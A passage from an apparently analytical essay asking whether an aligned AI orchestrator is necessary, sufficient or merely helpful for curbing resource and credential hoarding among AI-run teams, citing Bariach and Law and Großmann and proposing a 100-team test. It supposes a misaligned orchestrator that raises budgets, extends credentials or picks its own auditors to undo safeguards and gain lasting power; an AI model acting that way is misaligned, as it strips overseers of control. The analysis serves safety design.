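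Critics can reply that the planner may not learn about the problem in time. It has to think to measure hoarding, and it has to count resources that teams hold in unexpected ways. The planner also may not have the authority to change the rule. If fresh credentials make every job 10% slower and a competitor doesn't use them, the company may tell the planner to go back to the old rule. An aligned planner would explain the risk and then, in most cases, comply.

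These are failures of information and of the company's judgement rather than of alignment, so an aligned orchestrator is not enough. The orchestrator also needs good measurements, the authority to change its own rules, and a principal willing to accept the drawbacks of hoarding less. Inside one company, that combination might well be enough to keep hoarding rare, but it would not remove the pressure from competitors, which no orchestrator controls.

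### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

The arguments from selection, feedback and competition all count against the claim that an aligned orchestrator is enough. None of them shows that an aligned orchestrator is unnecessary or unhelpful, though people who reject the claim sometimes write as if they did.

The open agency argument suggests that the company may not need an aligned orchestrator if independent critics, monitors and fixed budgets can contain imperfect models. For simple jobs, it could use an ordinary program with no goals to hand out tasks. But an orchestrator that can raise budgets, extend credentials and choose its own auditors could undo every other safeguard, so the company would need it to be aligned. If engineers control those things instead, a misaligned orchestrator could still waste money and assign bad tasks, but it would find it much harder to gain lasting power.

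The least disputed claim is that an aligned orchestrator helps. Bariach and Law call training safe agents essential, and Großmann regards alignment as an important form of risk control. The defenders' reply about renewal rules is also best read as supporting this claim, because an orchestrator that cares about the result has a reason to look for hoarding and to report a rule that encourages it. An aligned orchestrator could help less than it seems to if the company relaxed its credential limits and audits because it trusted the orchestrator.

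None of these works compares an aligned orchestrator with an indifferent one over many rounds of selection, so it is unknown how much an aligned orchestrator helps. The company could run a small version of that test by giving two candidate planners the same 100 teams, putting the hoarding advice in the notes of ten teams, and seeing which planner changes the renewal rule and after how many rounds.
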